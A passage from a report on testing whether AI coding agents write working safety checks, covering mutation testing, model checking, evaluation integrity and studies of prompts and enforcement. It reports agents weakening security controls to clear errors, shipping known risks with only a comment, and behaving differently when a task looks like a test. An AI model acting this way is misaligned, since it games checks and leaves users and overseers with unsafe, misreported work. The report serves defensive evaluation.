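The removal step is a simple form of mutation testing, in which someone breaks the code on purpose to see whether a test fails. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, prefers the name "falsification test", because the changes are deliberate and test the hypothesis that the tests catch failures. Tools such as mutmut and cosmic-ray make the changes automatically, for example by turning `<` into `>`. For the chatbot, more specific changes would be more useful:

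| Change to a working program | Test that should now fail |
|---|---|
| Replace `if is_harmful(message)` with `if False` | A harmful typed message |
| Delete the check from the voice function | A harmful voice message |
| Check the message but not the document | A harmful document |
| Return "harmless" after a time-out | A harmful message during an outage |

If the tests still pass after one of these changes, they do not protect that part of the check. Some changes do not affect what a program does, and testers call the result an equivalent mutant. Barnes mentions these mutants as a complication, because no test can detect them. In a safety check, however, an equivalent mutant may reveal the fault that the removal test looks for.

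Mutation testing can also mislead when the tests use mocks. For example, the mocked test of the chatbot that looked for `flagged` in the wrong place fails if someone deletes the chatbot's `if` line, so the test scores well in mutation testing. With the real service, though, the original program still answers every harmful message. Mutation testing shows that a test detects changes to the code, but only the real service or a realistic stand-in can show that the code reads the verdict correctly. Mutation testing also cannot find a missing check, because there is no code to change.

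*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) recommends using mutation testing when deciding whether to release software that agents wrote. In its example, a service that stores private documents may go online only if the tests detect every deliberate fault in its access checks. Sion and April also planted 46 faults in three small services and compared the tests written by the agent that built each service with those written by a separate agent. The separate agent found more of the faults when it worked in a fresh session, without the builder's conversation. Using a model from another company did not increase the number. The result supports keeping the hidden tests separate from the assistant, but three services are limited evidence that the model's maker does not matter. The separate agent also occasionally wrote a test that required the wrong behaviour, so a person should review such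 tests before they affect a score.

### Reachability analysis and model checking

The harness can only send messages by routes that somebody has listed. Reachability analysis looks for the others. A tool draws a graph of which functions call which, and then searches for a path from an incoming message to the guarded action that avoids the check:

```
answer        ->  is_harmful  ->  generate_reply
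answer_voice  ->  transcribe  ->  generate_reply
```

The second path never passes through `is_harmful`, so the tool would report it even if no tester had thought of voice messages. The method is less reliable when a program decides at run time which function to call. It also can't detect whether the program acts on the verdict.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common cause of such gaps in AI-written code. Models often put a safety condition in the code that calls a function instead of in the function itself. In the paper's example, a function reads four bytes of memory without checking that four bytes are available. The program is safe as long as every caller checks first, but a new caller can omit the check. `generate_reply` has the same weakness, and moving the moderation call inside it would protect the voice route as well.

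Model checking goes further by examining what the program does on each path. A bounded model checker covers every possible input, but only for runs up to a chosen length. If any of those runs breaks a stated rule, the checker returns an example. For the chatbot, the rule could be that the program replies to a text only after that exact text has received a verdict of "not flagged". The model would represent the moderation service as a component that can return any verdict, an error or nothing. The checker could then find a bug that appears only after an unusual sequence, such as a time-out followed by an empty reply, which testing the evaluator's four faults separately would miss.

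A solver (a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions) can also find errors in arithmetic that are hard to see. Consider this check in the language C:

```c
if (n * sizeof(int) > LIMIT) return NULL;
int *numbers = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

The first line should refuse requests for too much memory. Suppose sizes have 32 bits and an integer takes four bytes. If `n` is 2<sup>30</sup> + 1, then `n` times four is 2<sup>32</sup> + 4, which does not fit in 32 bits and wraps around to 4. The check passes, and the program reserves four bytes for more than a billion numbers. *Broken by Default* used a solver to prove the existence of flaws that CodeQL missed, including unguarded multiplications of this kind. The researchers founded the company that makes the solver-based tool, so they had an interest in showing that scanners fall short. A proof also depends on its assumptions.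 For example, most current computers use 64-bit sizes, so this multiplication would not wrap on them.

BMC-Agent, a system by Sun and colleagues, uses language models to propose rules for each function and a conventional model checker to test the code against them. To save time, the checker replaces some functions with simplified versions called stubs. When it finds a violation, the system restores the real functions and reruns the check to make sure the stubs did not cause the problem. The system also classes a successful result as inconclusive if the checker tested no conditions. This test would have exposed the 67 empty checks in Wu's system.

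The researchers tested BMC-Agent mainly on operating systems, compilers and libraries, where the typical rule concerns memory. To check a web application, somebody would have to model each framework, database and online service it depends on. For most evaluations of generated chatbots, running the program against a stand-in is more practical. Model checking is better reserved for a small, critical part, such as the function that decides whether to reply.

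### Making sure the evaluation itself ran

An evaluation is also software, and it can fail in the same ways as the checks it tests. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied a healthcare platform whose operator had no formal training in software engineering. AI agents wrote the code and reviewed most of it. The researchers interviewed the operator twice and examined six months of project records. The four concerns they identified about the platform's automatic checks also apply to an evaluation of safety code.

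An evaluation can test whether a safety check observes the intended outcome. Several monitors confirmed that steps in a backup had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. A chatbot check makes the same mistake if it looks only for an apology and not for the intended outcome.

One audit on the platform stopped running without reporting a failure. To show that it ran, an evaluation should begin and end each batch with a program known to be broken. If the harness does not report the fault, the evaluator should discard the results in between.

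**Are missing results reported?** One report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If only eight of ten checks run and all eight pass, this method gives a pass rate of 100%. In the invented example, suppose 40 of the 70 programs that did not block harmful input had failed to start. Leaving them out would raise the blocking rate from 65% to 81%. The evaluator should report them as a separate group.

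A wrong evaluation result can do little harm if the evaluation only produces a report. The risk is greater if a company automatically withdraws a program because of the result or, worse, lets an agent rewrite a safety check until the score improves. One monitor misclassified long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

The operator had the agents deliberately recreate failures to see whether the tests detected them, rather than trusting a test because it passed. This is a single project, and Ferris and Bonilla do not claim that its methods made the platform secure. The incidents still show that adding checks also adds places where a failure can go unnoticed.

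### Objections to the design

A stand-in may be too simple. The real service has rate limits, slow responses and fields that the evaluator forgot to copy, so a program could pass the test and fail in use. The evaluator can reduce this risk by sending the same sample of messages to the stand-in and the real service and comparing the responses field by field. The evaluator should also run some of the generated programs against the real service, at least while it is working normally. Neither step helps if the service changes after the evaluation, so the evaluator should report the test date and the interface version with the result.

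Models may also pass a test by recalling the fix. SusVibes uses public projects, so a model may have seen the repair during training. Endor Labs had to correct some of its early scores, partly because agents had reproduced known fixes. It now keeps a few trap tasks, whose security tests require details that an agent is very unlikely to guess, so a pass leads to closer inspection instead of credit. Newly written applications and an invented service make recall much harder.

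A model may be more careful when a task looks like an evaluation, so the request should read like one from a customer, with moderation as only one of several ordinary features to build. The evaluator can also give the model a version of the task that openly mentions a test. If the blocking rate is much higher in that version, the model's behaviour depends on whether the task appears to be a test, and the lower rate is probably the better guide to ordinary use. Equal rates do not rule the problem out, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

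A program could get a perfect blocking score by refusing every message. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in SusVibes by giving credit for security only to features that also work. The chatbot test avoids it by including harmless messages that the program must accept. But an unfair functional test can fail a program for being secure. Some BaxBench tests use the password `pass1`, which Farinha's stricter programs rejected as too short. The harmless messages should therefore be ones that any reasonable filter would accept, such as a question about train times. Borderline messages belong in a separate test of the moderation model.

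Finally, failing open is sometimes right, as with the crisis text service, and a score that always rewards failing closed would penalise it. The evaluator can avoid this by stating the desired behaviour in some of the requests. One might require the chatbot to stop replying during an outage, and another might require it to continue and alert a member of staff. Programs should then lose marks for not doing what the request says, including those that continue but never send the alert. When the request does not mention outages, the evaluator should report how many programs fail open without treating them all as equally bad. It is probably a mistake for a film chatbot to answer everything during an outage, but for a crisis line it is more worrying if the assistant never asked what the owner wanted.

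## Whether better prompts, stronger models and current documentation help

People who want better safety checks from coding assistants disagree about what is going wrong. Some think the models are still too weak and that stronger ones won't have the problem. Others think current models can already produce what a secure program needs, but leave it out because nobody asks for it. A third group thinks even a capable model with good instructions will sometimes skip a check, so ordinary software has to enforce the rules. Some evidence supports each view, but none of the experiments below counted ineffective checks separately from missing ones.

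### Waiting for stronger models

The best argument for waiting for stronger models is that models have already stopped making some well-known mistakes. In *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?*, three Claude models wrote six programs that accept uploaded files. None of the six had path traversal, the flaw in the old file server, because each program either cleaned the file's name or stored the file under a new name. Models have improved on harder tasks too. Claude Fable 5.1 did far better on the extended SusVibes tasks than Claude Sonnet 4 had on the original ones.

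Veracode has the longest record, having given models the same kind of test since July 2025. The test has 80 functions, each with some code missing and a comment describing what that code should do. A model can complete each function securely or insecurely. Twenty functions test for each of four flaws: SQL injection, weak cryptography, cross-site scripting and log injection, in which a visitor enters text that forges entries in a program's log. The instructions don't mention security, and Veracode checks the completed code with its own scanner.

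The average pass rate was 55% in both the first report and Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), and 56% in Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) that summer. In October, Veracode (2026) announced an average of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. Veracode sells scanners, so it benefits when customers believe that models can't write secure code unaided. That incentive is a reason to be cautious about its gloomier conclusions, but it wouldn't lead the company to exaggerate an improvement.

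The new record is a smaller gain than the October announcement implies. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini a year earlier. The best models of 2026 therefore beat the best of 2025 by about one task, and each task is worth 1.25 percentage points. The averages are also harder to compare because they cover different models, 11 in the summer and 18 in October.

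Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, noticed that the 62% doesn't match Veracode's results for the four flaws:

| Flaw | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The October breakdown averages 50.4%, probably because it includes every model since the series began, while the headline covers only the latest group. The summer report fits this explanation. Its 11 new models average 56.3%, the headline figure, but its results by flaw average only 49%.

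If that is right, the table hides most of the recent progress. Suppose the breakdown covered 150 models before October, roughly the total Veracode gave in the spring. For the 18 new models to raise the average for cross-site scripting from 15.4% to 18%, their own pass rate *x* must satisfy

150 × 15.4% + 18 × *x* = 168 × 18%,

which gives about 40%. If there were only 100 earlier models, the answer is about a third. The same calculation for log injection gives about 14%. The newest models therefore seem to have improved considerably on cross-site scripting and hardly at all on log injection, though this is an inference from rounded averages.

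Veracode attributes the difference to the reasoning needed to prevent each flaw. A model can often prevent cross-site scripting by choosing a safe function for displaying text. To prevent log injection, it has to identify which data came from a visitor, and a single function may not show this. A coding agent can read the rest of the project, so agents may do better than the raw models in this test.

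The scores may also be too generous, because Veracode doesn't test whether the completed function works. The Checkmarx-funded study did test this, and none of its four models passed more than 36% of the tasks. One of them, GPT-5.5, scored 68% in Veracode's tests. The two studies used different tasks, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from Veracode's lack of functional tests.

Results for the newest models are scarce. Claude Fable 5.2 came out after Veracode's October report, and none of the prompting experiments below used Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 to write code. Most of the experiments used models from the first half of 2026, and the newest models in any of them were Claude Opus 5 and the GPT-5.6 family.

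### Seventy vulnerabilities, replayed

Deng and colleagues compared stronger models with better instructions in one experiment. They selected 70 vulnerabilities from their audit of deployed applications and restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared. They then asked an agent for the same feature again and checked by hand whether the same or a similar vulnerability had returned.

The baseline was a standard agent running GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range model, with a short request in the style of a non-expert. Seven other configurations each changed one thing. None of the requests mentioned the vulnerability. The team ran each of the eight configurations three times on each of the 70 tasks, for a total of 1,680 runs.

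| Configuration | Runs with the vulnerability, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Request for code "ready for production" | 23 | 11.0% |
| Security-hardening skill added to the agent | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request to review the changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
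| Detailed technical request | 96 | 45.7% |

The security-hardening skill is a file of instructions that the agent can consult while it works. It helped about as much as asking for production-ready code, which takes only a few words. Moving from the weakest model to the middle one also helped, but the strongest model did no better than the middle one.

All three attempts at a task had the same outcome 78% of the time, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between attempts. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, the 210 runs are equivalent to about 95 independent runs, and the margin of error on a difference between two configurations is about 11 to 13 percentage points. The large differences in the table are probably real, but the results for the strongest model, the well-structured code and the review are too close to the baseline to distinguish from it.

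Surprisingly, the detailed technical request nearly doubled the failure rate. Based on the agent's records, the researchers think it followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgment about security. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The added detail was about how to build the feature, so the result is not evidence against stating security requirements in detail.

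Four of the failure modes are especially relevant to checks that exist but don't work:

| Failure mode | Baseline | Production-ready | Hardening skill | Detailed request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that weaken a control | 48.1% | 25.9% | 25.9% | 55.6% |
| Demo-oriented design | 31.0% | 11.9% | 11.9% | 54.8% |
| Forgotten obligations | 28.6% | 14.3% | 28.6% | 52.4% |
| Incomplete propagation | 13.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 30.0% |

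Each row covers only 7 to 14 vulnerabilities, so the exact percentages mean little. Even with the best instructions, though, an agent clearing an error weakened a security control in a quarter of the runs, which is worrying. The skill seems to have helped agents apply a check to every route, but not to finish a check they had postponed.

The experiment left out fabricated assumptions, the failure mode that includes invented APIs, because such mistakes are hard to reproduce reliably. This was reasonable, but it removed the cases closest to a safety check that calls a nonexistent function and fails silently. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether any of the eight configurations would prevent such mistakes.

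The baseline rate also doesn't measure how often agents write insecure code in general, because the researchers chose tasks on which an agent had already failed, and these are probably harder than average. Nearly three quarters of the baseline runs avoided the flaw, but that doesn't prove that models have improved, since the original agent might have avoided it too on a second attempt.

Agents sometimes delivered insecure code even though they had explicitly recognised the risk. This happened in 90 of the 434 runs that reintroduced a vulnerability (20.7%). In these runs, the agent often added a warning, a comment or a recommendation instead of fixing the problem. An experienced programmer might act on such a warning, but someone who can't read code may not see it. In the other 344 runs, the agent may have been unaware of the risk or just not mentioned it.

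### Stating the requirement

If models know more about security than they apply, a short instruction might be enough to make them apply it. This is the strongest case for better prompts, and *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* supports it. In that study, Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 each wrote programs for four tasks, once from a neutral request and once with a sentence added. The added sentence said that the data was sensitive and that the program had to comply with SOC 2, but it didn't name any safeguards.

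The researchers had prepared a list of 12 to 15 safeguards or forbidden acts for each task. The table shows the share of the list that the programs satisfied, as a range across the three models:

| Task | Neutral request | With the SOC 2 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | 79–86% | 86–89% |
| Database configuration | 77–88% | 100% |
| File upload with personal data | 50–75% | 92–100% |
| Cloud storage tool | 47–50% | 87–100% |

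The added sentence also removed every seriously insecure construction that the researchers had found in the neutral versions. They report an improvement of 23 to 50 percentage points, but some results fall below that range. For the login service, the average for the two older models rose only from 82% to 86%, and the result for Fable 5 didn't rise at all. None of the login services had any provision for a second login step, such as a code sent to a phone, or any way to close an account. The researchers conclude that people have to request such features by name.

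Their explanation for the differences is that models include a safeguard when it is part of how people normally write that kind of code. Programmers who write a login page usually hash the passwords, and so do the models. In Terraform, a language for describing cloud systems, the definition of a database has a field for encryption right next to the other settings. A Python program that stores files in Amazon's cloud, by contrast, is complete after two calls:

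```python
s3.create_bucket(Bucket="customer-files")
s3.upload_file("contract.pdf", "customer-files", "contract.pdf")
```

Further protection requires separate calls, and the program runs without them. If this explanation is right, moderation should be vulnerable too, because a chatbot can reply without it. However, the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results. They had predicted 40% to 60% for the database configuration, but the two original models scored 77%. Four tasks can suggest such a pattern but are too few to confirm it.

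The cloud storage score also understates how well the models did. Since 2023, Amazon has encrypted new storage areas and blocked public access to them by default, so two of the safeguards scored as missing were already in place. Counting them raises the older models' score from 47% to 60% and narrows the gap with the database task from 30 points to 17.

Each percentage comes from a single program, and one item on the list is worth about seven points, so the study supports the large gains but not a ranking of the models. The bigger limitation for safety checks is that the researchers read the programs and never ran them. A program that requests encryption gets credit whether or not the request works. The study is good evidence that one sentence in the prompt makes models write more safeguards, but weaker evidence that the extra safeguards protect anyone.

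*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) tested a longer instruction on many more programs and did run them. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 each built 100 small and medium web applications twice, for a total of 400. The second time, the prompt included an extra paragraph asking for hashed passwords, protection against SQL injection, access control, secure cookies and several other safeguards. The same set of scanners then checked every application.

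The paragraph reduced the average number of findings from about 20 to 13.5 per application. After adjustment for other differences, the reduction was 35% (95% confidence interval 29% to 40%). It was about the same for both tools. Most of the reduction was in findings about settings such as security headers, cookie attributes and overly detailed error messages. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54.

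Settings such as secure cookies are useful, but they are the easiest part of the problem because a standard paragraph can tell an agent to apply them in any application. The rules for who may open which document differ between applications. This may be why the paragraph seemed to help less with complex applications, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Scanners also check access control poorly, because they lack the rules for who should be allowed to do what. Access control was the largest category in the audit of deployed applications. Nobody confirmed that any of the findings was exploitable, or that the requested safeguards worked.

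As a side effect, the paragraph roughly doubled the average number of packages that an application directly relied on, from about three to more than six. Among comparable Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 95% included a package for logins or sessions with the paragraph, compared with 45% without it. The agents apparently treated "hash passwords" as a feature to build even when there were no passwords.

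Each added package can bring its own vulnerabilities. Serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, though the rate per package did not increase. The choice of package mattered. Among the Node.js applications generated with the paragraph that used packages for password hashing, session storage or a database driver, 67 used at least one of three packages that are complicated to install, and these averaged 5.1 serious warnings each. Another 12 used only simpler alternatives and had none. Andročec therefore recommends naming the packages in the request, but found this pattern after the experiment and hasn't tested the advice.

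A paragraph written for every application will ask for things that some don't need. Farinha instead selected the requirements for each task. While the agent worked, a server searched a security manual for requirements that matched the request and returned them without sample code. On 59 DualGauge tasks, the share of programs that passed all security tests rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. Programs written with the requirements passed all nine log injection tests, while those written without them passed none. The sample is small, but it suggests that the poor log injection scores in Veracode's test don't reflect a fixed limit of the models.

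On BaxBench, the share of working programs that withstood the attacks rose from 65% to 86%. But fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18 out of 28. On DualGauge, the number that were both working and secure rose from 12 to 18 out of 59, which could still be chance. Some of the programs counted as no longer working were merely stricter than the tests allowed, as with the short password described earlier. Farinha wrote the requirements, and no expert has reviewed them.

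Another weakness of the DualGauge result is that the language model acting as judge gave a code comment as a reason for a pass in two of 371 security verdicts. Programs written with the requirements often contained such comments, which gave a requirement's identifier, similar to a label reading "access control, rule 4". The two errors don't change the overall result, but they show that asking for safeguards can also produce better-labelled code, which may mislead a reviewer who trusts the labels.

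A prompt for a safety check probably works better if it describes the required outcome rather than the mechanism. A coding assistant can satisfy "Add OpenAI's moderation service" with a call whose result the program ignores. A better request would be: "No harmful message may get a reply by any route, including voice messages and documents, and the chatbot must not reply while moderation is unavailable. Test each of these cases." This advice follows from the six conditions for a working check, but nobody appears to have measured how much it helps.

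### Supplying documentation and warnings

A model can't learn from a clear request alone that an API changed last month. Supplying current documentation should help more than training the model to forget the old call, which may leave it with no call to use. But older models often wrote code that did not run even when they had full documentation of a change.

Someone who asks for a feature rarely mentions a possible vulnerability, so a search based on the request is unlikely to find a warning about it. *SOSecure* (Mukherjee and Hellendoorn, 2025) instead searches after the model has written the code. It looks for Stack Overflow answers that contain similar code and have comments about security, then shows the model these discussions and prompts it to check whether the code needs changes.

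Using GPT-4o-mini, the system fixed 71.7%, 91.3% and 96.7% of the vulnerabilities in three collections of programs, compared with 49.1%, 56.5% and 37.5% when the same model reviewed the code without the discussions. Retrieving a relevant warning also worked better than telling the model which type of weakness to repair. GPT-4o-mini is old, and current models probably need less help with well-known mistakes, but the method may still be useful for problems that became known after a model's training ended.

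However, one of the paper's own examples shows how a repair can satisfy a scanner and protect very little. The original program takes a command from a web request and passes it to the system's shell. A retrieved comment warns against using the shell this way, and the model changes the program. In shortened form:

```python
command = request.args.get("command", "")
subprocess.call(shlex.split(command))
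```

The new version splits the text into a program name and its arguments, so an attacker can no longer attach a second command with a semicolon. But the feature itself is the problem, because it still lets any visitor choose a program for the server to run. A request containing `rm -r uploads` deletes the `uploads` folder if the server has permission to delete it. The revised code no longer triggers the warning, and it includes a comment that it helps prevent injection.

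The example also shows that retrieved advice can leave out facts about the application being built. The Stack Overflow comment was correct about the function call, but its author didn't know who would be able to use this web page. Official documentation has the same limit. A guide to a moderation service can give the right field name for the verdict, but it can't list the routes by which messages reach a particular chatbot. No published experiment appears to have measured whether current documentation leads assistants to write moderation checks that work.

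### Rules outside the model

The case for enforcement rests on the failures that remain after all of this help. In the replay, a request for production-ready code still left an 11% failure rate, and in 22% of cases the same agent with the same task and instructions produced the vulnerability in some attempts but not in others. Such odds add up quickly. If an application contained ten tasks as risky as those, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one vulnerability would be

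1 − (1 − 0.11)<sup>10</sup> = 69%,

compared with 95% at the baseline rate. Real applications probably contain fewer tasks this risky, since the researchers selected known failures. Even so, a large reduction in the risk of each task can leave a high risk for the application.

Instructions can also lose their effect during a long session, because the agent may give less weight to an early instruction or lose it when the software shortens the conversation to save space. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* therefore recommends keeping security rules in a file that the agent rereads in each session. These rules, like the hardening skill from the replay, are still only advice, so neither can stop an agent that recognises a risk and continues anyway.

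Deng and colleagues propose that the software around the agent should check a set of common security rules at every stage and block the work when a known risk remains unresolved, but they did not test this. The best measurement of blocking comes from the SilentGuard experiment, where withholding faulty data worked far better than advice. The agents in that experiment used unreliable services rather than writing code, so the result supports the general idea of blocking more than it supports this proposal.

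Enforcement could be fairly simple for a chatbot. The company could keep the access key for its language model in a small separate service, which would send each complete request to moderation and forward it to the model only after an explicit "not flagged" result. The coding assistant would be able to change the chatbot but would have no access to the key or the service. If it later added voice messages without a moderation check, those messages would still have to pass through the service. If moderation were down, the chatbot would send no reply.

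This design puts the safety check in one piece of code that a careful programmer can test thoroughly, which leaves fewer places to make mistakes. But if the separate service that runs this code reads the wrong field, every route is unprotected. The service also has to be the only way to get a reply, so a second key left in an old settings file would defeat the design.

A related approach is to make the easiest way of writing the code a safe one. A company could give its programmers and agents a function for creating cloud storage that always turns on encryption, access restrictions and logging, so they don't have to add these themselves. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* considers this more promising than instructions but does not test it either. Supabase's decision to close new database tables by default follows the same principle.

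Agents often clear errors by weakening whatever caused them, so they may weaken a rule that blocks their work. The rule must therefore be one that agents cannot change, or can change only with a person's approval. It must also test whether a protection works. Lovable's early security scan checked whether a database policy existed but not whether it restricted anyone's access, so blocking applications that failed the scan would have encouraged agents to add useless policies.

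Enforcement works best for rules that are the same everywhere, such as "encrypt stored files" or "moderate every message", and is much harder for rules that depend on the application. In a medical application, for example, a doctor may need to open a patient's file, while a receptionist may be allowed to see only the appointments. Software can reliably enforce that distinction only after someone who knows the clinic has written it down.
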